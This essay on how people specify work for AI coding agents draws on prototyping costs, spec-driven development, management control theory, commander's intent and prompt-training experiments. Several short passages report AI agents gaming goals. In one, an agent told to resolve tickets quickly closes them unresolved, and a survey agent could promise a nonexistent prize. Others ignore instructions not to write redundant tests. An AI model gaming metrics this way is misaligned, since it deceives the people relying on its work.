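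When he already has an example of what he wants, he gives it to Claude as a *reference*, preferably as source code, even if it is in another programming language. In one sample prompt, he points Claude to a Rust library that waits between retries exactly the way he wants, and asks for the same behaviour in TypeScript. Code contains much more detail than a screenshot, which shows only what something looks like.

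Shihipar doesn't expect any of this to find every problem, since some turn up only deep in the work. So he has Claude keep a file of implementation notes. If an unexpected case forces Claude to depart from the plan, it chooses the conservative option, records the change under "Deviations", and continues. He can then correct the decision or include it in the specification for another attempt.

His account of making the launch video for Fable shows that prototypes help people discover what they want only if they can recognize it when they see it. The footage looked muted. He knew that the remedy was colour grading (adjusting a film's colours), but he knew little else about it. He asked Claude for several versions to choose from, then realized that he couldn't tell which was good, so he asked Claude to teach him about colour grading first.

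### When a prototype is cheap

Swartout and Balzer's objection still holds when an AI does the building, but acting on it costs much less. Let k be the cost of a prototype, r the chance that it reveals a mistake in the specification, and D the extra cost of finding that mistake later. The prototype is worth building when

rD > k

Suppose a mistake would take four weeks to fix and there is a one-in-four chance that a prototype will reveal it. Then rD is one week. A prototype that takes a programmer two weeks to build isn't worth it, but one that an agent builds over lunch and the requester tries for half an hour clearly is. She can write a rough specification, look at the result, and write a better one. Feather's group already recommended crude prototypes for checking that a specification matched what people wanted.

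But a prototype tests only what people try. The undo stack would seem to work for anyone who made fewer than 1,000 changes, just as the lower limit on file names in Bun passed every test. Changing course later can also be hard. Shihipar warns that a small change in a specification can require drastically different code, and that an agent may struggle to undo its earlier work.

There may be another drawback if the requester does less thinking. The computer scientists Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that programmers had produced good software both by specifying first and by prototyping first. They suggested that the order mattered less than the fact that, with either method, programmers were thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they wrote the final version. Someone who glances at an agent's prototype and tells it to finish the job may not have thought carefully even once.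 To guard against this, Shihipar has Claude write a quiz about the changes after a long session, and he accepts them only when he gets every answer right.

AI can also do some of the specifying. An essay on the website of O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warns that a plain instruction to "write requirements" usually produces "polished fog". It recommends having one agent draft the smallest specification from which another could safely build, with its assumptions and open questions marked. A different agent then attacks the draft, looking for contradictions, untestable claims, and ways to pass every written criterion while defeating the purpose. This second agent might well catch the contradiction about reports, and it could at least ask what should happen when a stack is full. It can't settle whether trainees ought to see their old reports, because that depends on what the manager wants.

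### The dispute over specification-driven development

*Specification-driven development* turns this advice into a routine: developers and agents write specifications that guide the agents' coding. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a review of research, describes three versions, in which the specification has more and more authority:

- **Spec-first:** people write the specification before the code, and the code may drift away from it afterwards.
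- **Spec-anchored:** they maintain the specification alongside the code and use tests to keep the two in agreement.
- **Spec-as-source:** they edit only the specification, and the AI generates the code from it.

Several tools now organize work in this way, including GitHub's SpecKit and Amazon's Kiro.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes Grove's comparison of prompts to source code furthest. It argues that if an agent can regenerate a program from its specification at any time, the code is disposable, so engineers should review the specification instead of auditing the generated code line by line. Scott Logic adds that a company could move to a better programming language by regenerating its software, but admits that nobody yet knows how this will work in large companies over the longer term.

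Regeneration preserves only what the specification states. The two Sudoku solvers in Henniger and colleagues' experiment met the same specification, but one was hundreds of times slower. A company that regenerated the fast solver and got the slow one in its place would have a serious problem that no review of the specification had caught.

Dave Thomas, a programmer who helped write the Agile manifesto of 2001, thinks people have forgotten an earlier failure. In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, an essay from early 2025, he recalls how software companies took the *waterfall* method, which moves in stages from requirements through design to code, from the first diagram in a paper by Winston Royce. Royce went on to explain that each stage would probably reveal errors in the one before, and that an error found late might have begun many stages earlier. Thomas says the method's advocates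 didn't read that far. In 1995 the Standish Group reported that companies cancelled almost a third of software projects and finished only one in six on time and within budget.

Thomas's explanation is that people don't know what they want, so small mistakes in the early documents grew at every stage. The Standish figures alone don't prove this, since projects also fail because of bad management or impossible deadlines. Thomas also observes that some waterfall projects succeeded because the teams ignored obviously wrong instructions and talked to each other. This matters more for AI, because an agent may not do the same. Shihipar finds that if his instructions are too specific, Claude follows them even when it should change course.

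Advocates have a partial answer. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) has the team check the code against the specification at the end of each round and, if the two don't match, fix whichever is wrong. This isn't a waterfall if the rounds are short, and Thomas himself describes good agile work as a series of tiny waterfalls that each take minutes. His criticism applies mainly to people who write one long document and expect the agent to get everything right from it.

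But checking code against a specification doesn't help when both contain the same mistake. The O'Reilly essay argues that the specification needs its own review before anyone builds from it. A specification may contradict itself, or cover the normal case but omit what happens when a service fails halfway through. It may also state precisely something its author didn't mean. The code can then look coherent and pass every check, so people search for the fault in the wrong place.

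The essay recommends different amounts of specification for different work. Simple data processing should get a detailed specification, because its rules are easy to state and test. Exploratory work needs less, mostly boundaries and a note of which decisions a person must make. Chains of agents need the most, because each agent treats the previous one's output as true. If each of five agents had a 90% chance of understanding its instructions correctly, and their mistakes were independent, all five would understand correctly only 59% of the time.

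It also advises shortening a specification as the code grows. A design document that still describes deleted parts of the program gives an agent two conflicting accounts to follow. It suggests keeping the business reasons, the safety limits, and the few invariants that nobody should have to rediscover.

Most evidence on how spec-driven development works in practice has come from companies that sell the tools. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and examined 266 active public software projects. They found that implementation detail in a specification may help the agent but makes the document go out of date sooner. Interviewees mostly described checking code against the specification when they finished a change, not later. Mismatches can easily develop after that check,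 which suggests that keeping a specification consistent with the code is harder than writing one. This evidence does not settle whether the method produces better software. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* notes a lack of benchmarks for testing whether the resulting programs meet their requirements.

### Whether knowing how to build helps

Developers' accounts of supervising agents offer another test of whether knowledge of implementation gets in the way. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), written by a developer with more than 20 years' experience and published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, lists mistakes that coding agents made over several months, grouped by how far the damage would have spread.

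Some mistakes only wasted time. An agent blamed a failed build on the build settings, when it had actually copied in files made for a different type of processor. The developer had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent. Other mistakes would have annoyed the whole team. When a build ran out of memory, an agent raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. Another agent set up an application so that people needed two commands to start it instead of one.

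The developer's experience mattered most with the worst mistakes, which would have gone unnoticed for weeks or months. Agents rebuilt parts of the interface that already existed, wrote redundant tests, and made code more complicated than necessary. The program still worked, so a user would have had no complaint.

Agents also misunderstood requirements, often because the developer hadn't described them in detail. Catching these mistakes took attention rather than special programming skill, so someone who knows what the software is for may be able to correct its visible behaviour without being able to build it.

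Many of the hidden faults could also have been prevented by requirements, such as reusing existing components, letting people start the application with one command, and fixing the cause of a memory error before raising the limit. None of these requirements specify how to write the code. But knowing to ask for them takes experience maintaining software, just as giving Parnas's stack a maximum depth took an understanding of memory. Writing them down doesn't fully solve the problem either. The developer gave the agents custom instructions not to write redundant tests, and they still frequently did.

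This is one developer's experience with the tools of March 2025, and some details are now badly out of date. The developer could not imagine AI autonomously writing 90% of a team's code within a year. Fourteen months later, Claude wrote the Rust version of Bun, though Sumner, who directed the work, had created Bun and knew its code in detail.

Knowledge also helps only if people use it. Kasibatla and colleagues cite a study that found developers working with agents tend to overlook common quality checks. A developer who asks for a Redis cache may know how to measure which part of a page is slow but not do it. If she measured first, she might find that a single database query takes three of the four seconds the page needs to load, and ask instead for a page that loads in 200 milliseconds and always shows current prices.

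## Managers' habits, and what research on human delegation shows

Managers regularly ask other people for results, so they should find specifying easier than programmers do. Mollick concluded from his MBA class that many people already have the skills they need to work with agents, because these are the skills of basic management. In One Useful Thing, he writes that many fields have documents for turning one person's idea into someone else's actions. Architects write design intent documents, film directors hand over shot lists, and US Marines issue orders in five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, administration and command). He says that all of these work remarkably well as prompts, but gives no test results.

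Some of these documents prescribe a lot of method, such as shot lists that set out exactly what the crew will film. A reader of the essay also objected that managers only think they know what they want, and that explaining a plan often changes it. Managers also have a reputation for dictating how people do their work. They might be able to say what they want without saying how, and still choose not to, so it helps to look at ability and habit separately.

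### Supervising the work or judging the result

Dictating the method sometimes makes sense. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) argued that a manager can measure only what people do and what results from it. Her choice between the two depends on whether she knows which steps lead to success and whether she can measure the output.

Judging output can save a lot of supervision. In a parts company that Ouchi studied, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. A purchaser sent a description of the item to three or four manufacturers, compared their prices, and considered how reliable each had been, without having to study how their factories worked.

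Suppose a chain of garden centres asks an AI agent to run a customer survey. Each part of the job fits a different one of Ouchi's four cases:

| Does the manager know the right steps? | Can she measure the output? | What to control | Ouchi's example | Part of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Steps or output | The Apollo Moon programme | Adding up the answers |
| No | Yes | Output | A fashion boutique | Writing an invitation that gets customers to reply |
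| Yes | No | Steps | A tin-can factory | Picking 1,000 customers at random |
| No | No | Neither; rely on shared values | A research laboratory | Advising what the company should sell in ten years |

When someone else adds up the answers, the manager could prescribe the formulas or check the result by recounting a few questions herself. Ouchi's rule is to choose whichever takes less effort, which here is the recount. With Apollo, anyone could see whether the capsule had come back, but one failure would have been so serious that hundreds of controllers watched every step.

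**Writing the invitation.** Nobody knows a formula for a good invitation, but the company can count replies, so the manager should ask for a high reply rate and leave the wording to the agent. However, the reply rate may not measure quite what she wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes customers' tickets without resolving them. The survey agent could similarly get more replies by promising a prize that doesn't exist. Ouchi's boutique judges its buyers on several numbers, including sales, profit margins and how far it has to mark down their leftover dresses. The manager could likewise count complaints as well as replies, and she could forbid promises the company won't keep.

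**Picking customers at random.** A list of 1,000 random names looks much like a list of the 1,000 customers whose records loaded first. But the steps are simple: number all the customers, have a random number generator draw 1,000 different numbers, and save a log. The manager should prescribe these steps and check the log. (The tin-can factory is an odd example, since anyone can inspect a can. Ouchi's point is that if every step went right, nobody needs to.)

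**Advising on the next ten years.** Nobody knows the steps that lead to a good strategy, and it will take ten years to see the result. Ouchi says organisations in this position choose people who have already absorbed the right values, which he calls *clan* control. An AI model has values from its training, but they aren't this company's. People in a clan learn those values from stories and ceremonies, which can take years. The manager would have to write some of them down for the model, for example that the owners would rather stay small than borrow.

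There is some evidence that this helps. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with a simulated law enforcement task, in which people ranked possible courses of action and the researchers calculated how well the rankings agreed. The results supported the idea that leaders and subordinates interpret an intention more similarly when the leader makes the values behind it explicit.

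A manager can do the same with an agent before she trusts its advice. She ranks a few options, has the agent rank them without seeing her answer, and compares. With n options, and d for the difference between the two ranks of an option, a standard measure of agreement is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If the agent ranks five strategies as she does but swaps the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The disagreements are more useful than the number. For example, if the agent's top-ranked strategy needs a large loan, she has probably forgotten to mention how the owners feel about debt.

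Most jobs need more than one kind of control. In *Organizational Control*, Ouchi and Maguire (1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that supervising behaviour and measuring output were not substitutes. *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* nevertheless cites a paper by Ouchi as an example of an older view that one kind of control replaces another. In the survey, the manager can prescribe the random draw and still judge the invitation by the replies it gets.

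### Mission command

Armies have long used *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. The German army developed this approach, called *Auftragstaktik*, in the early 19th century in response to Napoleon's way of fighting. Its leaders accepted less control in exchange for officers who would act on their own when a battle became confused.

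The US Army adopted part of the idea in 1982, when it added *commander's intent* to its doctrine. Its 1993 field manual describes this as a concise statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. People two levels down must understand the intent, and it should still guide them when the plan no longer applies.

The purpose works as a second postcondition. Suppose a unit has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't reach a town before Thursday. Holding the bridge is Q, and keeping the enemy out of the town until Thursday is a broader condition, Q′. If the bridge collapses and the enemy heads for a ford downstream, holding the bridge no longer helps, and the unit needs to know Q′ to see that it should defend the ford instead.

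Officers who know the doctrine still slip into prescribing method. The 97 intent statements that the psychologist Gary Klein collected ran from 21 to 484 words and often didn't follow the Army's guidance. One brigade commander took pride in his intent statements, but the one he wrote for an exercise in California mostly told each unit where to go and what to do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify, he answered with some frustration that if the battalion didn't get its part right, another task force wouldn't get through. He had now explained why the battalion's job mattered, which was arguably more useful than the long statement.

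Commanders can also prescribe too little. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a destination, a route and 48 hours, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later thought he had given his commanders too much independence. Someone who assigns parts of a job to several AI agents could easily repeat his mistake, because each agent can follow its instructions perfectly while none covers the gaps between their tasks.

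Stating the purpose clearly matters most when the people doing the work can't ask questions. According to the Marine Corps Association's *simple orders in complex warfare*, a commander has a greater responsibility to state intent clearly when communications are more likely to fail. An agent that works overnight while its manager sleeps is in much the same position as troops who can't reach their commander.

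### How often subordinates matched the intent

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well officers in four active-duty US battalions get their intent across. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He had a week to write a detailed order, including a statement of intent, for his four company commanders, who then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back to him.

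Next, each company commander received two reports on the imagined battle. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the company could still achieve the battalion commander's larger goal. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and needed to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to handle both. The battalion commanders said what they would expect the company commanders to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether the answers matched.

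The company commanders' decisions matched their battalion commanders' in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right decision by luck. In three others, the battalion commander accepted a decision that was substantially different from his own. If those six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34%.

Thirty-two cases from four battalions is a small sample. Even if every case were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 53% would run from about 36% to 70%. The study also had no comparison group with more detailed orders. But more detail about the original mission probably wouldn't have helped, since in one report the company couldn't carry out the mission and in the other it had already done so.

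The readers were partly to blame. Company commanders who matched the intent had referred to it and to the rest of the order, while those who didn't had mostly ignored it. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the whole battalion's goal. Others wouldn't act without more information. Sometimes the two levels of command disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

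The battalion commanders led people for a living and had a week to write, and their subordinates came from the same profession. Even so, the subordinates made the decision their commander intended only about half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers already have the skill.

The briefings didn't prevent this either, although every battalion commander had heard his subordinates' plans and had a chance to correct them. A manager who reads and approves an agent's plan makes the same check, which covers what the agent will do if things go as expected. She could also ask what it would do if its main approach failed or if it finished early, and compare the answers with her own.

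### Why people keep control

Some managers dictate the method because they think the job needs it. Experiments suggest that people also like making decisions enough to pay for it.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had pairs of people choose one project from many. One project was best for the first player, the *principal*, and a different one was best for her partner. The projects all looked alike at first, and each player decided how much effort to put into finding out what the projects were worth. The principal had the right to choose the project, but she could give that right to her partner beforehand. Doing so gave him more reason to make an effort, because he could pick his favourite.

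When the partner's favourite also paid the principal well, the principal could expect to earn more by delegating, but principals delegated in only about 40% of these cases. Their own estimates of the partner's effort implied that delegating would usually earn them more, so they weren't too pessimistic about their partners.

Being overruled seems to have bothered the principals. Sometimes a principal who had delegated learned which project she preferred and then saw her partner choose his own. She earned the same as a principal who had learned nothing, but she was less likely to delegate in the next round.

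Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed the conflict of interest. Participants could bet on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering a different one. They had already estimated the chance of each, so the researchers could separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, compared with the 56.4% expected if they had cared only about money. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings from the bet to stay in control.

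The difference comes to about one decision in twelve. In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Owens and colleagues reported that the most common premium was zero and that some people preferred not to be in control. They suggested that a preference for control might lead an executive to micromanage subordinates who know more than she does. Their participants were mostly students answering puzzles, so this is only a possible reason why managers micromanage, and the experiment doesn't show how many do.

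People show the same reluctance with machines. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they could unless they could slightly influence the result. A manager who finds it hard to leave the method to an agent might therefore find it easier if she keeps the last edit. She can always do this with a draft because she is free to reject it, whereas Fehr and colleagues' principals were bound by their partner's choice.

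### Why people explain badly

Managers who are happy to give up control may still leave out something important without noticing. Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford showed how easily people can do this. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

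A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps, so she struggles to imagine hearing only knocks. A manager who writes "send the usual summary to the board" has a similar problem, because she remembers last month's summary and the complaint about its length. Written instructions carry far more information than taps, so their failure rate should be lower than the tappers' 97.5%. The more useful finding is that the tappers had so little idea how often listeners recognized the tune.

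They did find out quickly, because a listener who named the wrong song had obviously misunderstood. An AI system that misunderstands "the usual summary" still produces a neat summary, but of the wrong kind, and a manager who only skims it may not notice the mistake before the board does.

### Leading AI agents and leading people

The best evidence that skill with people carries over to AI comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). In the study, 249 people each led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half of the leaders started with the human groups and the rest with the AI groups.

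The groups solved *hidden-profile* puzzles, in which each member has clues that the others lack. In one puzzle, they had to identify the species of a strange fish and the virus that had infected it. Some clues ruled out an answer ("no yellow spotted scales, so not the Yellowfish"), while others were true but irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and say how likely each answer was.

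A good leader, one standard deviation above average, solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a bad leader, one standard deviation below. A bad leader's typical answer was close to a blind guess.

Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents. The correlation between their average scores was 0.67. Luck in either test lowers this figure, so the researchers corrected for it. If R is a test's *reliability*, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between leaders, the correction is

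corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(R for the AI test × R for the human test)

This gave a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.88. Some leaders may have been quicker typists or better at puzzles, so the researchers adjusted for such skills, which they had measured beforehand. The corrected correlation was then 0.69.

With both human and AI groups, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but didn't use more words. They also tended to say "we" and "us". Positive emotion was associated with better results only in human groups.

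This partly supports Mollick's view that managing AI is like managing people. The followers held the facts, and the leaders had to draw them out and decide. That is a large part of working out what a client wants, but the leaders weren't really specifying work, because they didn't have to describe a result and leave someone else to produce it. The AI agents also received much the same instructions as the human followers, and GPT-4o is an old model. The researchers haven't yet checked whether scores on their test predict success in real workplaces.

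The study also gives reasons to doubt that people in charge are especially good at this. Leadership scores were unrelated to age or education, which is some evidence against the idea that years of experience build the skill, although plenty of older people have never managed anyone. People who overestimated their own performance were keener to lead (the correlation was 0.29 for AI groups and 0.27 for human groups). In separate research on managers, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues found that decision-making skill and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) predicted performance. They argue that organisations should choose managers for their skills rather than their desire to lead. If companies often promote whoever wants the job, being a manager is weak evidence of being able to specify work well.

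### Where an AI differs from a subordinate

Some lessons from managing people apply to AI agents better than others, partly because an agent usually has no shared history with the person instructing it. *Auftragstaktik* depended on senior officers knowing each subordinate well enough to decide who needed detailed orders. An employee who has worked for a manager for three years knows that "soon" means today. An agent can get that information only from its instructions, its files or any saved notes.

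It's unclear how much shared history helps, though. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no clear advantage. The study was small, so it could have missed a real effect. Still, a manager probably shouldn't assume that her long-serving staff understand her much better than an agent does.

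Repeating work also costs much less. An employee who writes three versions of a report and sees two of them go in the bin will resent it, while an AI, as Mollick says, doesn't mind. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being what the manager wants, the chance that at least one of n attempts will do is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is often smaller, because attempts from the same incomplete instruction tend to fill its gaps in the same way. The manager also has to read all three versions, and if each attempt sends a different email to the same client, she can't take them back.

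Motivation also matters less with AI agents. Ouchi warned that close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so that they merely comply and then need even closer supervision. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, between 30 and 50% of the people without authority made no effort, although a small effort would nearly always have been worthwhile. An AI agent is unlikely to lose motivation because its instructions are too detailed, so one good reason for leaving employees alone hardly applies to it. The case for leaving an agent's method open rests on the quality of the work and the manager's time.

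Pay and promotion, which keep many employees' interests close to the company's, don't apply to AI agents either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the remaining controls as human review and limits built into the agent. But an agent may act on sources the manager never sees, such as a supplier's web page that she would have dismissed as advertising.

Finally, an agent may not object to a bad order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how a steep *authority gradient*, a large gap in status or experience, can stop junior workers from raising concerns, and suggests something similar may happen with AI. But employees have more ways to resist. They can ask a colleague whether the boss is serious, delay, or refuse, as many of the people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments did when someone told them to cheat. A manager who relies on her staff to catch her mistakes has to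 ask an agent explicitly to do the same. She could tell the survey agent to check the questions before it sends anything, and to stop and report any that would push customers towards the answer she hopes for.

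## Whether the skill can be taught, and whether practice alone builds it

Beginners can learn to state requirements better in under an hour, at least when they can see an example of the result. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 30 novices. Half practised stating requirements for 40 minutes and nearly doubled their scores. The other half spent the same time on a general prompting tutorial and free practice with ChatGPT, and barely improved.

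### Learning to describe Tetris

Before and after the training, each participant had 20 minutes to write prompts that would reproduce two finished programs, a game and a chatbot. They could play the game, and they read sample conversations to work out the chatbot's rules. The games came from a university programming course, whose teachers had added unusual features so students couldn't get their homework from an AI model. The course's version of Connect 4, for example, crossed out the winning cells.

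Each score was the average of the percentage of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of its features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

The requirements group trained on a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. They didn't write any prompts. Instead, they described each program to a tutoring system, which compared their descriptions with an expert's list and gave three kinds of feedback:

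- A chatbot offered hints. If a learner swapped the rows and columns of the Tetris board, it suggested that she check the dimensions. If she forgot the title, it asked what was on top of the board.
- When she got a requirement right, the expert's version appeared in a document beside the chat, such as "Render the game board (8 rows by 6 columns)".
- When she got one wrong or left it vague, the system could show her a faulty game that matched her words. If she wrote only that keys move the pieces, she might see pieces that could move upward.

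Like the imagined developer who returns an empty list to pass a sorting test, the faulty game shows the learner what her wording allows.

The comparison group watched a 20-minute video on clear instructions, personas, formats and examples. They then practised writing prompts for the same Tetris game and proofreader, and could run the code ChatGPT gave them.

| | Requirements training | Tutorial and practice |
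|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average gain | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Time spent on the second test | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Length of prompts in the second test | 796 characters | 458 characters |
| Changed a requirement when revising a prompt | 8 of 15 people | 2 of 15 people |

The trained group's average rose to 40.9%, a gain of about 1.3 times the standard deviation of their scores before training. That is a large effect for 40 minutes of work.

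Participants improved mostly by leaving out fewer requirements. Omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while wrong requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Ma and colleagues also found that prompts with more omissions led to worse programs (a correlation of −0.49), whereas wrong requirements made no visible difference (0.05). They suggest that models can correct a wrong requirement more easily than supply a missing one. That may be true, but participants wrote so few wrong requirements that the experiment could hardly have detected their effect.

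Some of the gain may also reflect extra effort. The trained group wrote prompts 74% longer and spent five more minutes on them, and half of the score measured how many requirements a prompt contained. But the programs also improved, by 12.7 points compared with 25.4 for the requirements, so at least some of the added text was useful. A third group, told only to list every feature they could see, would have shown how much the tutoring added.

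The trained group was still far from mastery. After training, they averaged 41% and the best score was 63%, while experts in the pilot studies had earned full marks.

The experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts, because the second test came straight after the training. The experiment was also small, with 15 people in each group. Participants always had a finished program to copy, so the scores measure how well they could state requirements, not how well they could decide what they wanted. The manager who sends Priya to London has no finished trip to look at. Someone who does have a working example can often give it to an agent instead of describing it, as Sumner did with the old version of Bun.

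Copying an example is still a good exercise because the example serves as an answer key. If a learner invents her own game, a tutor can't easily tell her which requirements she has forgotten.

### Whether a tool or a better model can replace the training

Ma and colleagues also ran everyone's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts automatically. On average, it added 0.5 missing requirements per person and corrected 0.3 wrong ones. The tool raised the comparison group's gain from 0.7 to 7.3 points, which closed about 36% of the gap with the trained group.

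The tool was good at filling in ordinary requirements, such as announcing a tied game, which GPT-4o left out unless the prompt mentioned it. But it never added a request to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked one. It also made some prompts worse. Five participants asked for a list lettered A, B, C, and the tool changed the letters to numbers for four of them. When two others used the word "interactive", it added a requirement for a full web application, which the model built badly.

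Prompt Maker rewrote each prompt without asking the user anything. An agent that asks questions first, like those in Li and colleagues' tests, can probably do better if the user knows the answers.

A better model didn't replace the training either. When Ma and colleagues gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model designed to reason before it answers, the trained group's gain grew to 23 points and the other group's to only 2. The newer model met more of the requirements in the prompts, so people who had stated more requirements benefited more. Both models are now old, but much newer ones still missed many unstated requirements in Liu and colleagues' tests.

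### Other short courses

A second randomized trial found a smaller and less certain effect. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) gave engineering students a 45-minute lesson on describing a program to an AI model. The lesson covered inputs, outputs, how to get from inputs to outputs, unusual cases, and what to do when a prompt fails. Students also learned a template that ended with an example. A comparison group spent the 45 minutes learning to read Python code.

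Each of the test's eight problems showed only some inputs and the correct outputs. A student might see the list −2, 0, 5 become a list containing only 5, and have to tell the model to remove every number that isn't positive. As in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the target already existed and the student had to put it into words.

Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points among students who took the lesson and 1.1 among those who didn't. After adjustment for students' backgrounds, the estimated effect of the lesson was about three quarters of a problem, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to one and a half problems (p = 0.056). The lesson probably helped, but the 55 students in the analysis were too few to be sure. Only the students who took the lesson had practised on problems in the test's format, which may account for part of their advantage. Tran and colleagues didn't retest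 the students later.

Students' confidence rose much more than their skill. On a scale converted to percentages, students who took the lesson became 35.4 points more confident about using AI models for programming. The comparison group became 21.9 points more confident, although they had learned nothing about prompting and their scores had barely changed. People's own reports of improvement are therefore weak evidence that they have improved.

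This is a reason for caution about *Prompt Coach* (2026), a study of an AI tutor for professional developers. All participants agreed that the tutor had improved their prompts, and their scores rose. But an AI model graded the prompts with the same setup that the tutor used during the lessons. The developers may have learned to write better specifications, or just to satisfy that grader.

Before the tutoring, the developers averaged 80 for clarity but only 51 for including constraints and 53 for handling errors. A course for professionals like them should therefore probably spend little time on clear writing. Onagh and Nayebi's template addresses their weaknesses more directly because it has headings for invariants and edge cases.

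*Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) reports that, after a lesson, students improved on all six components of a prompt for asking an AI system to help with learning. One of the 22 students partly covered one component before the lesson and covered all six afterwards. However, graders checked for the components the lesson had just taught. The result shows that students can quickly learn to follow a checklist, but not that they could write one for a new kind of task.

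### Why practice can fail to teach

The comparison group in Ma and colleagues' experiment practised with the same programs as the trained group and learned almost nothing. They had only about 20 minutes, so the result isn't evidence about months of use. But Ma and colleagues also cite a 75-minute study in which novice programmers may not have improved, even though they could see the generated code and its test results.

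Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, show how practice goes wrong. They examined prompts written by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. The students saw a few test cases, described the function they wanted, and found out whether the model's code passed. They could revise the description as often as they liked.

One function had to calculate a grocery bill. For six cartons of eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49, two loaves at $3.50 and a 7% tax, the arithmetic is

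(6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 15.4401

One student's first prompt described the multiplication and the tax but not the rounding, so the code failed a test whose expected output was 15.44. She noticed why and added a sentence about two decimal places, and the new code passed.

Another student also left out the rounding, along with one other fact. The student made a trivial change, then added detail about the list of groceries, which the prompt had already described well enough. The next attempt supplied the other missing fact, so only the rounding was still missing. Many classmates who reached this point added it and passed, but this student gave up.

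Lucchetti and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all the problems. Prompts that lacked a necessary fact nearly always failed, and students who got stuck usually kept changing the wording without adding information. The model used in the original exercise is long out of date, and newer ones might guess the rounding. But Ma and colleagues saw similar behaviour with ChatGPT. When their comparison group could revise a prompt, five of the 15 changed nothing and eight changed only things like wording or grammar.

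A user can see from a failed attempt that something is wrong, but she may have to work out for herself that a requirement is missing. If she blames her phrasing, she can practise for a long time without learning to look for what she left out. The Tetris tutor pointed users to missing requirements, which is probably why 40 minutes with it helped more than free practice.

### When trial and error works

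People adjust to a model without being taught when they can easily see how close their results are to the target. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an AI image generator in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Each person had at least ten attempts, with the target picture and their earlier results on the screen. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

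DALL-E 3 users got closer to the target, and they also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts again on DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, p) be the average similarity to the target when model m follows prompts p, and let p₂ and p₃ be the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The total gain is then

[Q(3, p₂) − Q(2, p₂)] + [Q(3, p₃) − Q(3, p₂)]

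The first bracket, the gain from using the better model with the old prompts, was 0.0084. The second, the gain from the new prompts, was 0.0079. So about half of the improvement came from people changing what they wrote. But the whole improvement was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, of which the new prompts account for about 0.09.

The longer prompts gave no significant advantage on DALL-E 2, so people had adjusted their prompts to what their model could use. In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target picture or changed what the person had meant.

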